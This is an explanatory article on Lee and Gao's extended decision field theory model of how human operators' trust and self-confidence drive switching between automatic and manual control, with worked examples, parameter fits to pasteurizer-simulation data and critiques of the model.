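# John D. Lee and Ji Gao's computational models of trust and reliance on automation

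## What a model of reliance on automation has to explain

An operator who supervises an automated plant can usually leave the process under automatic control or take over by hand. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Pilots, ships' officers and control-room staff all do some of it, and they can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The review also cites paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Researchers use "misuse" for inappropriate reliance like the crew's and "disuse" for the rejection of capable automation.

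In 2006, John D. Lee and Ji Gao, then at the University of Iowa, published a mathematical model that tracks an operator's trust in automation step by step and predicts when the operator will switch between automatic and manual control. They based the model on experiments with people running a simulated plant and on a theory of decision making from mathematical psychology. Gao and Lee, with Yi Zhang, later extended it to several linked operators, and in 2026 Lee and Vianney Renata modelled how trust spreads or diverges within a team.

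### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had used the word to mean an expectation about what someone will do, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguish these meanings with a framework from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of using the automation instead of manual control.

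An operator's reliance on automation may not match their trust in it. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators also sometimes deliberately let performance suffer to learn how a system behaves. A researcher who only counts the minutes spent under automatic control has measured reliance, and needs to know more about the situation before inferring trust.

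Self-confidence here means the operator's confidence in controlling the system by hand. It matters because the operator is choosing between manual control and automation, and has an opinion of both. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were self-confident, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be inaccurate. In another experiment they cite, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

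### Lee and Moray's experiments

Lee began measuring these attitudes with the psychologist Neville Moray at the University of Illinois. In an experiment published in 1992, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be set to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial, and encountered pump faults on trials 26 and 40. According to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for all the trials on another.

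Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply when it failed. After a passing fault, trust took several trials to recover. If the fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it, which suggests that the ratings reflected trust in particular pieces of equipment rather than a general feeling about the plant.

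Lee and Moray first fitted an ordinary regression, which predicted trust from two things in the current trial: the plant's performance (output divided by input) and whether a fault had occurred. That left out memory, so they moved to a time-series model. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, discuss the equation, which in full reads:

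T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust in trial t, P is performance, F marks a fault, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ set the weights of performance and faults. The φ terms carry over effects from earlier trials. The most important is φ₁, which sets how much of the last trial's trust carries into the current one. If φ₁ were 0.5 and the other lagged terms were zero, half of a drop in trust would remain after one trial, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Lee and See call this lag inertia and describe the same pattern as exponential, with the largest effect felt immediately and a residual effect spread over time.

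The ratings themselves have a weakness. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions presented trust as one of four criteria for assessing the plant's performance, alongside predictability, dependability and faith. This may have led participants to tie their ratings more closely to performance, which is one of the model's two inputs.

Later experiments with other tasks gave similar results. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid on a screen beside an autonomous searcher that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets it found. When the searcher's capability changed from trial to trial, a time-series model described trust better than a regression without memory, though the gain in predicting the next rating was moderate. Yang and colleagues had 75 people do a picture-recognition task with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and asked them to rate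 their trust after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. The 1992 data had shown the same imbalance but included only a couple of fault episodes, whereas Yang and colleagues' participants saw failures regularly.

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment dealt mainly with trust. In their next paper, in 1994, they turned to reliance and found that operators' use of the automatic controllers followed the difference between trust and self-confidence. Use also depended on how much the operator had used the automation before and on a bias particular to each operator. Reliance therefore had inertia, and two people with the same ratings of trust and self-confidence could still behave differently.

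Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that a time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Those figures are high for human behaviour, but a model with a separate bias for each operator has some freedom to fit whatever that operator did. Lee's third experiment partly addresses this concern. The model again described the use of automation under different fault conditions, and the individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they reflected real differences between operators.

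The operators also tended to run a whole trial either on automatic, when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, or by hand, when it fell short. A plot of automation use against the difference between trust and self-confidence is therefore an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, rather than a straight line. Any explanation of how operators choose has to account for this shape.

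### Why a statistical fit was not enough

By the early 2000s, researchers had conceptual models, such as the one in Lee and See's review, that gave a plausible psychological account of reliance without quantifying it. They also had time-series and regression models, which described existing data statistically. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) wanted a quantitative model whose parts represent steps in an operator's thinking and whose predictions researchers can test in new settings.

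As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues observe, the 1992 equation does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of past trust, performance and faults. It also needs measures of performance and faults as inputs, and these must be redefined for each new task. The coefficients are arguably of little help to a designer, too. A clearer display for the pumps, for example, would presumably change how quickly trust responds to a fault, but no term in the equation represents the display. To find out how trust would change, an engineer would have to build the display, run the experiment again and refit the coefficients.

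### Decision field theory

Gao and Lee drew the psychological process in their model from decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, preference builds up over time, with random fluctuation, until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. The theory thus models the wavering before a choice, whereas most theories of choice use a person's options and values to predict only which option the person will pick. *Decision Making*, on Townsend and Busemeyer's laboratory page, lists among the theory's predictions the probability of choosing each option as deliberation goes on and the average time a decision takes. By the time Gao and Lee used it, other researchers had applied the theory widely. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) covers applications that include choices between risky actions, choices between options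 with several attributes, and the prices people put on gambles.

Gao and Lee explain the theory with an operator who must choose between automatic and manual control without knowing which of the two a fault will strike. The payoffs are arbitrary numbers:

| Operator's choice | Fault in the automation | Fault in manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control | −500 | +500 |
| Manual control | +200 | −200 |

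Automation has the larger stakes both ways. Using it well pays more than using manual control well, and using it badly costs more.

While deliberating, the operator shifts attention between the two possible faults. The theory weights each fault by the attention it is getting at that moment and uses the weights to average each option's payoffs. This average is the option's momentary value, called its valence. Suppose attention to an automation fault averages 0.3 and attention to a manual fault 0.7, and the operator values each payoff at its face amount. The mean valence of automation is then 0.3 × (−500) + 0.7 × 500 = 200. For manual control it is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (−200) = −80. The difference, which Gao and Lee write as d, is 280 in favour of automation.

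Attention wanders around these averages, so the difference changes from one sample of thought to the next. With weight w on an automation fault and 1 − w on a manual fault, it comes to 700 − 1,400w. Whenever w rises above one half, the operator leans for that moment towards manual control, even though automation is better on average. Preference is the running total of these differences:

P(n) = P(n−1) + d + ε(n)

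Here n counts the samples, and ε(n) is the part of the difference that comes from wandering attention. Four samples whose weights average 0.3 might go like this, starting from a preference of zero:

| Sample | Attention to an automation fault | Valence of automation | Valence of manual control | Difference | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 200 | −80 | 280 | 280 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −100 | 40 | −140 | 140 |
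| 3 | 0.2 | 300 | −120 | 420 | 560 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 400 | −160 | 560 | 1,120 |

The operator chooses automatic control when preference rises above a threshold, θ, and manual control when it falls below −θ. With a threshold of 1,000, this operator wavers at the second sample and settles on automation at the fourth. With a threshold of 250, the operator chooses automation at the first sample. But with a low threshold, the choice can also depend on a single stray thought. Had the operator started with a weight of 0.7 on an automation fault, preference would have gone straight to −280 and the operator would have taken manual control. The theory uses the threshold to explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy, since a cautious decision maker sets a high threshold, takes longer and errs less often.

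Two refinements complete the version that Gao and Lee took up. Preference need not start at zero, since a person may come to the choice already inclined one way. And old samples may fade, which the theory handles with a growth–decay rate, s:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + d + ε(n)

Without decay, average preference grows by d = 280 per sample throughout deliberation. With the decay parameter s at 0.1, it levels off around d/s, or 2,800, and the operator's preference will reach a higher threshold only if a run of random fluctuations pushes it there.

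Gao and Lee thought that preference in this theory closely resembled trust as Lee and Moray had measured it. Both change over time and fluctuate as attention moves between events. Both have inertia because they depend on their own earlier values, and both start from a bias that differs between people. The threshold can also explain the all-or-nothing use of automation, because an operator who has crossed it stays with one mode until preference moves far enough in the other direction.

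The likeness is limited because the two kinds of inertia operate on different timescales. In decision field theory, inertia acts in the moments before a single choice, but in the pasteurization plant it lasted from trial to trial, across many choices and several days. The 280 points of drift in the example come from payoffs and average attention that stay constant while the operator thinks. If a pump in a plant starts to fail halfway through a shift, the advantage of automation can shrink or reverse.

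The operator's choices also affect what the operator can learn. Someone who takes over by hand finds out how well manual control works, but may lose sight of how the automation would have done. Lee and See describe two operators whose initial levels of trust differ slightly, but enough that one engages the automation and the other doesn't. The one who engages it sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other gets little evidence that might change a low opinion, and may come to trust it even less. The small initial difference grows large because each decision shapes the information available for the next. Nobody had applied decision field theory to such a chain of decisions before Gao and Lee, who extended it so that the operator's beliefs about the automation and manual control change with experience between choices.

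## Building the model: how beliefs become trust and a switch of control

Gao and Lee call their version extended decision field theory (EDFT), and it runs as a loop. At each step, the operator gets some information about how well the automation or manual control is working and revises a belief about it. These beliefs shape trust and self-confidence, and if one exceeds the other by enough, the operator switches control. The mode in use affects what the operator can see at the next step. The sequence follows Fishbein and Ajzen's chain, with trust and self-confidence as the attitudes, preference as the intention and reliance as the behaviour.

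### Capability and belief

The loop starts from two numbers supplied as inputs: the automation's capability and the operator's capability when controlling the system by hand. The automation's capability covers both how often it fails and how well it does the task when nothing is wrong.

*Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the experimenters set capability directly. The 63 participants tried to keep a circle on a scrolling line, either by steering with the arrow keys or by handing over to an automatic controller. In each mode, only a set share of the steering commands got through, from 30% to 70%, and this share was the capability of the participant or the controller. Participants were not told the shares, so they had to judge them from how well the circle stayed on the line. They used the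 automatic controller more when its capability was higher and when their own was lower.

An operator in the model is in the same position and works from beliefs. When the operator can observe a capability, C, the belief about it, B, moves part of the way towards the true value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

Here n is the step number, and the same equation applies to both automation and manual control. The parameter b₁ represents the interface and is at least 1. At b₁ = 1, the belief matches the true capability one step late. At b₁ = 2, it closes half of the remaining gap at each step, and at b₁ = 10 it closes a tenth. A larger b₁ therefore means a less transparent interface, even though Gao and Lee describe b₁ as the level of transparency.

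The 1992 equation had no term for the display, but this model has one, b₁. An engineer can use the model to calculate how a given reduction in b₁ would change trust, but would need an experiment to learn how much a particular display would reduce b₁.

When the operator can't observe a capability, the belief drifts back towards its starting value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)[B(initial) − B(n−1)]

The parameter b₀ is also at least 1 and sets the speed of the drift. At b₀ = 1, the belief returns to its starting value at once, as if the operator had forgotten everything since, while at a very large b₀ it stays where the last observation left it. The drift is an assumption, and it has a considerable effect on how operators return to automation after a fault.

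### Two types of automation

The choice between the two equations depends on what the operator can see. Gao and Lee call automation mode-independent if the operator can always observe its capability, and mode-dependent if the operator can observe its capability only while using the automation. For example, air traffic controllers can watch how a radar is performing even when they don't accept the information it provides, but people can find out how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works only by using it.

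The distinction draws on a classification by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who divided automation into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting decisions and carrying out actions. The radar belongs to the first type and the sorter to the last. Lee and See had pointed out that these types differ in how much an operator can observe without relying on them.

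Evidence about manual control can also depend on the mode in use. An operator who leaves a plant on automatic for a month gets no new evidence of how well they would run it by hand, so the belief behind their self-confidence drifts in the same way.

### From belief to preference

Trust, T, and self-confidence, SC, each follow the corresponding belief with a lag:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(automation, n) + ε(n)

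SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + sB(manual, n) + ε(n)

The parameter s is the growth–decay rate from the original theory. At s = 1, trust equals the current belief apart from noise. At s = 0, belief has no influence and trust changes only at random. Values in between give trust its inertia. Gao and Lee use the same s for trust and self-confidence to keep the model simple. The noise, ε, has mean zero and variance σ² and represents everything besides perceived capability that affects them, such as wandering attention.

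Preference is the difference between the two:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Both noise terms carry over into preference, so its noise has a variance of 2σ².

Subtracting the two equations gives the formula from decision field theory with one change. In the extended version, each step adds only s × d rather than the whole difference between the options, d, so average preference levels off at d instead of d/s. The difference d is now the capability of the automation minus that of manual control.

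Gao and Lee made this change because they assumed that an operator with enough time would form a preference that reflects the true difference between the two modes. Under the old formula, s affected both how strong the final preference was and how quickly the operator reached it. If the automation is better by 0.3, an operator with s = 0.5 would settle at a preference of 0.6, while a slower operator with s = 0.1 would settle at 3 from the same evidence. In the extended version, both settle at 0.3, and the second takes longer. They reach 0.3 only if they can observe both capabilities. Otherwise, preference settles at the difference between their beliefs, which may be wrong.

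The original theory accounts for risk through the payoffs of each choice. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues credit the extended version with this too, but its equations contain no payoffs, and d depends only on capability. If two controllers are equally reliable but one can burst a pipe when it fails, the extended model can represent the difference only through the operator's threshold for switching.

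### When the operator switches

Operators switch modes only when they prefer the other mode by more than a threshold, θ. An operator on automatic control stays there until preference falls below −θ, and one on manual control stays there until it rises above θ. When θ is low, operators switch often, and when it is high, they may never leave the mode they started in.

Gao and Lee expect the threshold to be higher when a decision is important, complex or risky, as in the original theory. But the plant keeps running under manual or automatic control while the operator deliberates. A high threshold therefore makes the operator slower to take over from failing automation and slower to return to it. When the automation is failing, the delay may be the greater danger.

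The last of the six parameters is the initial bias, z, which is trust minus self-confidence at the start. A positive z favours automation, and a negative z favours manual control. It reflects the operator's general disposition, past experience and what they have heard from others. Gao and Lee tie z to the initial beliefs, so it sets both the starting preference and the values to which unobserved beliefs return. In their simulations, the second effect was much stronger. An initial opinion soon stops mattering if the operator can always see the thing it concerns, but can influence the belief indefinitely if the operator cannot see it.

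Four of the six parameters (s, σ², θ and z) come from the original theory. The two new ones, b₁ and b₀, link one decision to the next by governing what the operator learns in between.

The operator's choices change what the operator knows but don't affect capability or anything else in the plant. Morita and colleagues see the theory's strength as its ability to apply to many kinds of automation, but they note that it contains no knowledge of any task and so can't predict how well a person will perform. They built its basic assumptions into ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that includes the time people take to see and to press keys. ACT-R's rule for learning from rewards has the same form as the belief equation, with a learning rate in place of 1/b₁.

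### A worked example

This example uses several of Gao and Lee's parameter values but is not theirs. It leaves out noise so that readers can check every step by hand. Let b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27. The operator starts on automatic control, with trust and belief in the automation both at 1. Manual capability, the operator's belief about it and self-confidence all stay at 0.7. Then a fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2.

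| Step | Belief in the automation | Trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

At the first step, the belief falls from 1 to 0.6, halfway to 0.2, and trust falls from 1 to 0.8, halfway to the new belief. By the second step the operator prefers manual control, but doesn't take over until the fourth, when preference passes −0.27.

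If the display is less clear (b₁ = 10) and everything else stays the same, the operator takes over at step 13. Preference falls from −0.246 at step 12 to −0.271 at step 13, which only just crosses the threshold for switching.

A sluggish operator with a good display would behave the same way on average. If b₁ stays at 2 and s drops to 0.1, trust goes through the same values as with b₁ = 10 and s = 0.5 (0.96, 0.90, 0.84 and so on), and the switch again comes at step 13. This happens because trust follows capability through two lags in a row, and either one can be the slow one. So when the operator can see the automation throughout, an engineer can't tell from the average course of trust whether to improve the display or look for the cause in the operator. The engineer could distinguish the two cases by collecting separate ratings of belief and trust, or by looking at the noise, which fades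 more slowly when s is small.

The threshold also creates a range in which the mode depends on the operator's history. Preference eventually settles at the automation's capability minus 0.7. This operator will therefore leave automatic control only if capability stays below 0.43, and will return only if it rises above 0.97. Between those values, operators stay in the mode they are already using, so two who see the same display can be in different modes. Engineers call this dependence on the direction of change hysteresis, and Lee and See had suggested that a dynamic model of trust might describe it.

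### After the fault is repaired

Suppose somebody repairs the automation right after the operator in the first example takes over at step 4, so its capability returns to 1. If the automation is mode-independent, the operator can watch it working, and preference climbs from −0.35 through −0.21, −0.05, 0.08, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.25. It passes 0.27 at the seventh step after the switch, when the operator goes back to automatic.

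If the automation is mode-dependent, the operator doesn't learn of the repair. Trust keeps falling for two more steps, to 0.29, because it is still adjusting to the low belief. With b₀ = 50, the belief then moves slowly back towards its initial value of 1, closing a fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step, and the operator returns to automatic after 161 steps.

That return depends on the operator's initial belief, not on evidence. If nobody had repaired the automation, the operator would still have gone back to it after 161 steps, found it faulty and taken over again four steps later. A second operator, who starts with trust and belief at 0.9 instead of 1, also returns in seven steps if the automation is in view. If it isn't, that operator's preference cannot rise above 0.2, so it never reaches the threshold. As with Lee and See's two operators, a small initial difference has a large effect.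 When the automation is out of view, the operator who starts at 1 returns late and the one who starts at 0.9 never returns.

The drift can also give odd results. At b₀ = 1, the operator who can't see the automation forgets the fault at once and returns to using it after five steps, sooner than the operator who watches the automation recover.

Noise softens these contrasts. A random rise in the operator's preference for automatic control can cross the threshold well before the drift would, and once back on automatic, the operator sees that it works. Operators in the model rediscover good automation by accident in this way. Real operators also experiment on purpose, but the equations don't include this.

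### Why trust recovered in some experiments and not in others

Gao and Lee simulated a fuller version of this contrast, with noise. The automation was better than manual control while it worked and worse during faults, and manual capability stayed constant. They set b₁ to 1, so the display caused no extra delay, and made manual control observable at all times. The only difference between the two runs was whether the simulated operators could see the automation while working by hand.

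Reliance was the same in both runs until the automation recovered. Operators in both runs then tended to stay on manual control for a while because of inertia, but those who could see the automation went back to it sooner.

Gao and Lee used this result to make sense of conflicting experiments. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, trust didn't fully recover after the pump became reliable again. But in studies published in the early 1990s by Victor Riley and, separately, by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants went back to the automation as soon as it recovered. A pump controller is mode-dependent, and Gao and Lee suggest that the type of automation may be one reason for the difference.

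The suggestion is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Gao and Lee gave one group of simulated operators information that the other group lacked, so some difference in recovery was almost certain. The simulation shows that visibility could produce both patterns, but not that it did so in the experiments, which also used different tasks. A direct test would give operators the same automation and vary only whether they can see how well it would perform while they work by hand.

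A system's type is also not always obvious. Gao and Lee tested their model in an experiment with a pasteurization plant much like Lee and Moray's, yet they treated its automation as mode-independent. Every trial began on automatic and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout, so each operator saw the automation at work before deciding whether to take over. The label thus depends on how people work with a machine as well as on the machine itself. By the same reasoning, a plant manager could make mode-dependent automation more visible by starting each shift on automatic.

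More recent data at least fit the quick recovery. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study with 20 participants, found that trust fell after the automation first failed. Trust was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended, and it kept rising over the next measurements. The model would produce this pattern if the drivers could see the automation working again, but the ratings alone can't rule out other causes.

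The slow recovery has a close parallel outside automation, which researchers who study learning from experience call the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) traces the name to a 2001 paper by Jerker Denrell and James March. People avoid what has gone badly, so they gather no evidence that could correct a bad impression, but they keep testing good impressions. Online reviews show the same bias, because a product with poor reviews attracts few buyers and so gets few new reviews. The 2024 paper proves that the bias remains even if people merely sample the disliked option less often, whereas earlier theory had assumed that they avoid it altogether.

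That result is relevant to the many systems that fall between Gao and Lee's two types. An operator working by hand may occasionally check the idle controller's readings and so get partial information about it. If distrust makes those checks rarer, a bad impression should still outlast the fault, though not for as long as when the operator sees no readings.

Operators may check automation more often when they distrust it, however. In the fourth experiment of his thesis, Lee found that operators monitored automation they didn't trust more often, and Lee and See cite work by Bonnie Muir and Moray suggesting that people check highly trusted automation less. Where the operator can see the automation in either mode, more checking under distrust would speed up recovery after a fault, and less checking under high trust would slow the detection of new faults. In EDFT, trust affects what operators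 learn only by changing which mode they use, so b₁ stays the same within a mode however suspicious the operator has become.

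## Setting the parameters and testing the model against operators

Gao and Lee tested their model on data from a 2002 study at the University of Iowa by Katrina See, Lee's co-author on the 2004 review. See studied how adding sound to a plant's display affected operators' reliance on its automation. The 24 participants ran a simulated juice pasteurizer much like Lee and Moray's, trying to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Each trial lasted four minutes and began on automatic control, which the operator could leave at any time.

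Half the participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the other half heard noise unrelated to it. On the first day, everyone trained and then completed six trials without faults. On each of the next two days, they completed six more trials without faults, then ten in which faults grew steadily larger. The faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on the other, and half the operators had the automation faults first. The two sounds and two fault orders made four conditions, with six people in each.

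Gao and Lee calculated the share of each trial that each operator spent on automatic control. Nearly every operator used automatic control for either all of a trial or none of it. When the automation began to fail, some operators switched to manual control, and more switched as the faults grew.

Gao and Lee then simulated 100 operators over the last 28 trials. They assumed that faults alone determined capability, so they took the capability of both automatic and manual control in every trial from See's schedule of faults. They treated manual control as mode-dependent, because an operator could find out how well it worked only by taking over.

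### Choosing the parameters

Decision field theory has rules for turning the features of an experiment into parameter values. Gao and Lee followed these rules where they could. Otherwise, they mostly tried different values and kept those that made the simulation resemble See's data. They note that this informal search may have missed better values.

Lee and Gao took the growth–decay rate, s = 0.5, from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. But each step in the 1992 equation was a whole trial, whereas a simulated operator in EDFT can switch modes several times within a trial, so the same value makes trust change much faster in EDFT.

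Lee and Gao set the interface parameter, b₁, to 2 with the informative sound and 10 with the noise, because See's participants seemed to sense the automation's capability better with the sound. They ruled out b₁ = 1 because the pasteurizer's display was not perfectly transparent. The initial bias, z, is 0.3 in favour of automation, since operators in See's study and earlier ones had shown a bias in that direction. They set b₀, which governs how beliefs drift when the operator can't observe a capability, to 50.

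The original theory derives the noise from the average gains and losses of each choice. The pasteurizer task had no obvious table of payoffs, so Gao and Lee searched for the noise level too, and settled on σ² = 0.1 with the sound and 0.2 with the noise. The theory also makes the threshold a multiple of the noise in preference, and the multiple depends on the time limit for the decision. Here there was no time limit, so they used a constant, and their simulations suggested 1.9:

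θ = 1.9√(2σ²) = 0.27

This arithmetic works only if 0.1 is the standard deviation, σ, and not the variance, σ². A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a square root of 0.141 and a threshold of 0.27, as printed, whereas a variance of 0.1 would give 0.447 and 0.85. The paper's other worked threshold, 5√(2σ²) = 0.7, also requires σ = 0.1, so 0.1 is probably the standard deviation.

Anyone rebuilding the model needs to know whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance of the noise. Suppose an operator believes that the two modes are equally good, so that only noise moves preference. Preference will lie beyond 0.27 in either direction at about 10% of steps if 0.1 is the standard deviation, but at about 60% if it is the variance. In the second case, the simulated operator will switch back and forth in a way that See's operators did not.

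### How well the model fits

The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time:

| Condition | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Noise, automation faults first | 74% |
| Sound, automation faults first | 77% |
| Noise, manual faults first | 77% |
| Sound, manual faults first | 79% |

See's participants had also rated their trust and self-confidence, and Gao and Lee compared the average ratings with the simulated ones. When manual faults came first, the correlation for trust was 0.90 with the sound and 0.89 with the noise. When automation faults came first, it was 0.73 with either. For self-confidence, the correlations were 0.82 when automation faults came first. When manual faults came first, they were 0.86 with the sound and 0.47 with the noise. Gao and Lee attribute the low 0.47 mostly to one participant, whose self-confidence fell drastically when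 the faults began and who could change the average considerably in a group of six.

The model also reproduced a less obvious pattern in the self-confidence ratings. In the sound condition with manual faults first, people's self-confidence dipped only slightly during those faults, then rose markedly when the automation failed and they took over. The simulated operators' self-confidence rises at the same point because they start with a low opinion of manual control and can correct that opinion only by controlling the system manually.

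Gao and Lee also checked for the S-shaped link between preference and reliance that Lee and Moray had found. They fitted a logistic curve to the simulated operators' use of automation, with an R² of 0.97. On this curve, an operator whose trust equals their self-confidence has about a 61% chance of using automatic control. The chance rises to 95% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5, and drops to 11% when trust is 0.5 lower. But the R² measures how closely the curve fits the model's own output, not human data. The fit confirms that the model produces the right kind of curve, as any model with a threshold probably would.

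### How much the data constrain the model

Gao and Lee varied the parameters one at a time in the condition with sound and manual faults first, where the chosen values had explained 79% of the variance:

| Parameter | Chosen value | Trial value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ (threshold) | 0.27 | 0 | 6% |
| θ | 0.27 | 0.7 | 4% |
| b₁ (interface) | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| b₁ | 2 | 100 | 35% |
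| s (growth–decay rate) | 0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| s | 0.5 | 1 | 77% |
| σ² (noise) | 0.1 as printed | 0 | 48% |
| σ² | 0.1 as printed | 1 | 65% |
| z (initial bias) | 0.3 | −0.8 | 75% |
| z | 0.3 | 0 | 77% |
| z | 0.3 | 0.8 | 29% |

The threshold matters most. Without one, simulated operators switch modes repeatedly within a trial, and with a threshold of 0.7 they never leave their starting mode. See's operators did neither, so the data support a threshold between zero and 0.7, but comparing only these two extremes can't show how precisely the data determine it.

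The evidence for inertia is much weaker. When s = 1, trust follows belief without adding a lag, yet the fit drops by only two percentage points. When b₁ = 1, belief follows capability as quickly as the model allows, and the fit improves slightly. Either lag can substitute for the other, and Gao and Lee never removed both at once because they changed one parameter at a time. Fitting the reliance data may require little inertia beyond what the threshold provides.

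See's trust ratings show inertia, and less of it with the informative sound. The model matches this difference because Gao and Lee gave the sound condition a smaller b₁. But they chose the smaller value after seeing that people in that condition sensed the automation better, so the match isn't a successful prediction.

Setting s = 0 provides a baseline, because capability then has no influence and, after a few trials, each simulated operator is equally likely to be in either mode. This random behaviour still explains 38% of the variance, probably because it reproduces the tendency to spend whole trials in one mode. Almost half of the 79% therefore requires no response to the faults.

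A strong initial bias towards manual control barely changes the model's fit, but a strong bias towards automation makes it much worse. The automation is always in view, so operators soon correct a low opinion of it, but not a low opinion of manual control. Setting b₀ to 1 or 10 billion worked almost as well as setting it to 50, which improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three. Gao and Lee acknowledge that setting b₀ to 1 would greatly simplify the model, but they kept the parameter for systems in which both modes are hard to observe.

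### Gao and Lee's defence and the limits they state

Gao and Lee cite and accept an argument by the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler that readers learn little from a good fit unless they also know how flexible the theory is and how variable the data are. A flexible enough model could fit almost any result.

Lee and Gao defend the six parameters by saying that each stands for a particular psychological process. They also count only five as free, since the threshold depends on the noise. They consider this "relatively parsimonious" for a model that predicts trust and self-confidence as well as reliance.

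This count understates the number of free parameters. Tying the threshold to the noise removes one but adds another, the multiplier of 1.9, which Gao and Lee also chose to fit the data. The noise and b₁ also have separate values for the two kinds of sound. For each kind of sound, though, the same settings worked for both orders of faults. A stricter test would be to choose the values using only the operators who met manual faults first, and then predict what the others did.

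Gao and Lee list other limits. Researchers have no standard way to measure the two capabilities that the model takes as inputs, and a single number is a crude description of a complex system. Faults were a reasonable stand-in for capability in the pasteurizer, but they might not be in systems where outside disturbances also affect performance. Many real systems offer more than a choice between automatic and manual control. All the data came from one task, so Gao and Lee call for tests in more varied settings.

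Their use of group data is another difficulty. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) warn that averages can mislead when people learn in different ways. In some theories of learning, a person keeps an estimate until it seems wrong, then changes it in one jump. If six operators jump at different times, their average can look like the smooth curve that EDFT predicts for each of them. In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, a thesis that Lee supervised, Li (2023) found that trust diverged between people who used unreliable automation. An average would hide this divergence too.

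Experiments that Strickland and colleagues describe provide some support for the belief equation. Participants classified ships with an automated aid and estimated its reliability after each piece of advice. Their estimates followed changes in its true reliability with a lag, and the latest result had a large effect, as one would expect from the equation. But the participants saw individual successes and failures, whereas operators in EDFT receive information about the automation's true capability directly, though sometimes slowly.

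### Later models of a single operator

Gao and Lee compared EDFT with earlier models by discussing what each one represents, without fitting them all to the same data. One later comparison did fit models to the same data, but it didn't include EDFT. In that comparison, a 2021 model by Guo and Yang predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's 1992 equation and a third model. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, successes and failures add different amounts to a running tally, and predicted trust is the share of the tally that comes from successes. The model doesn't predict when an operator will switch.

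The driving-like experiment by Morita and colleagues comes closer to testing part of EDFT. They built four versions of a simulated participant in ACT-R and ran each 500 times in the 25 combinations of automatic and manual capability that people had faced. In the basic version, the decision to leave a mode depended mainly on how well that mode was working. The second added EDFT's comparison, so the simulated participant could switch to automatic only if its trust was at least as high as its self-confidence, and the reverse for manual control. The third instead corrected how rewards built up, because delays in pressing keys gave manual control fewer chances to earn them. The fourth included both changes.

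| Version | R² for use of automation | R² for number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| With trust compared to self-confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| With corrected rewards | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| With both | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The comparison improved the fit with or without the corrected rewards. This result, from a different task and a different kind of model, is good evidence for one of EDFT's assumptions. But even the best version switched more often than people did. Its rule allows a switch as soon as trust and self-confidence are equal, whereas EDFT requires a gap between them, so adding a threshold might have reduced the switching.

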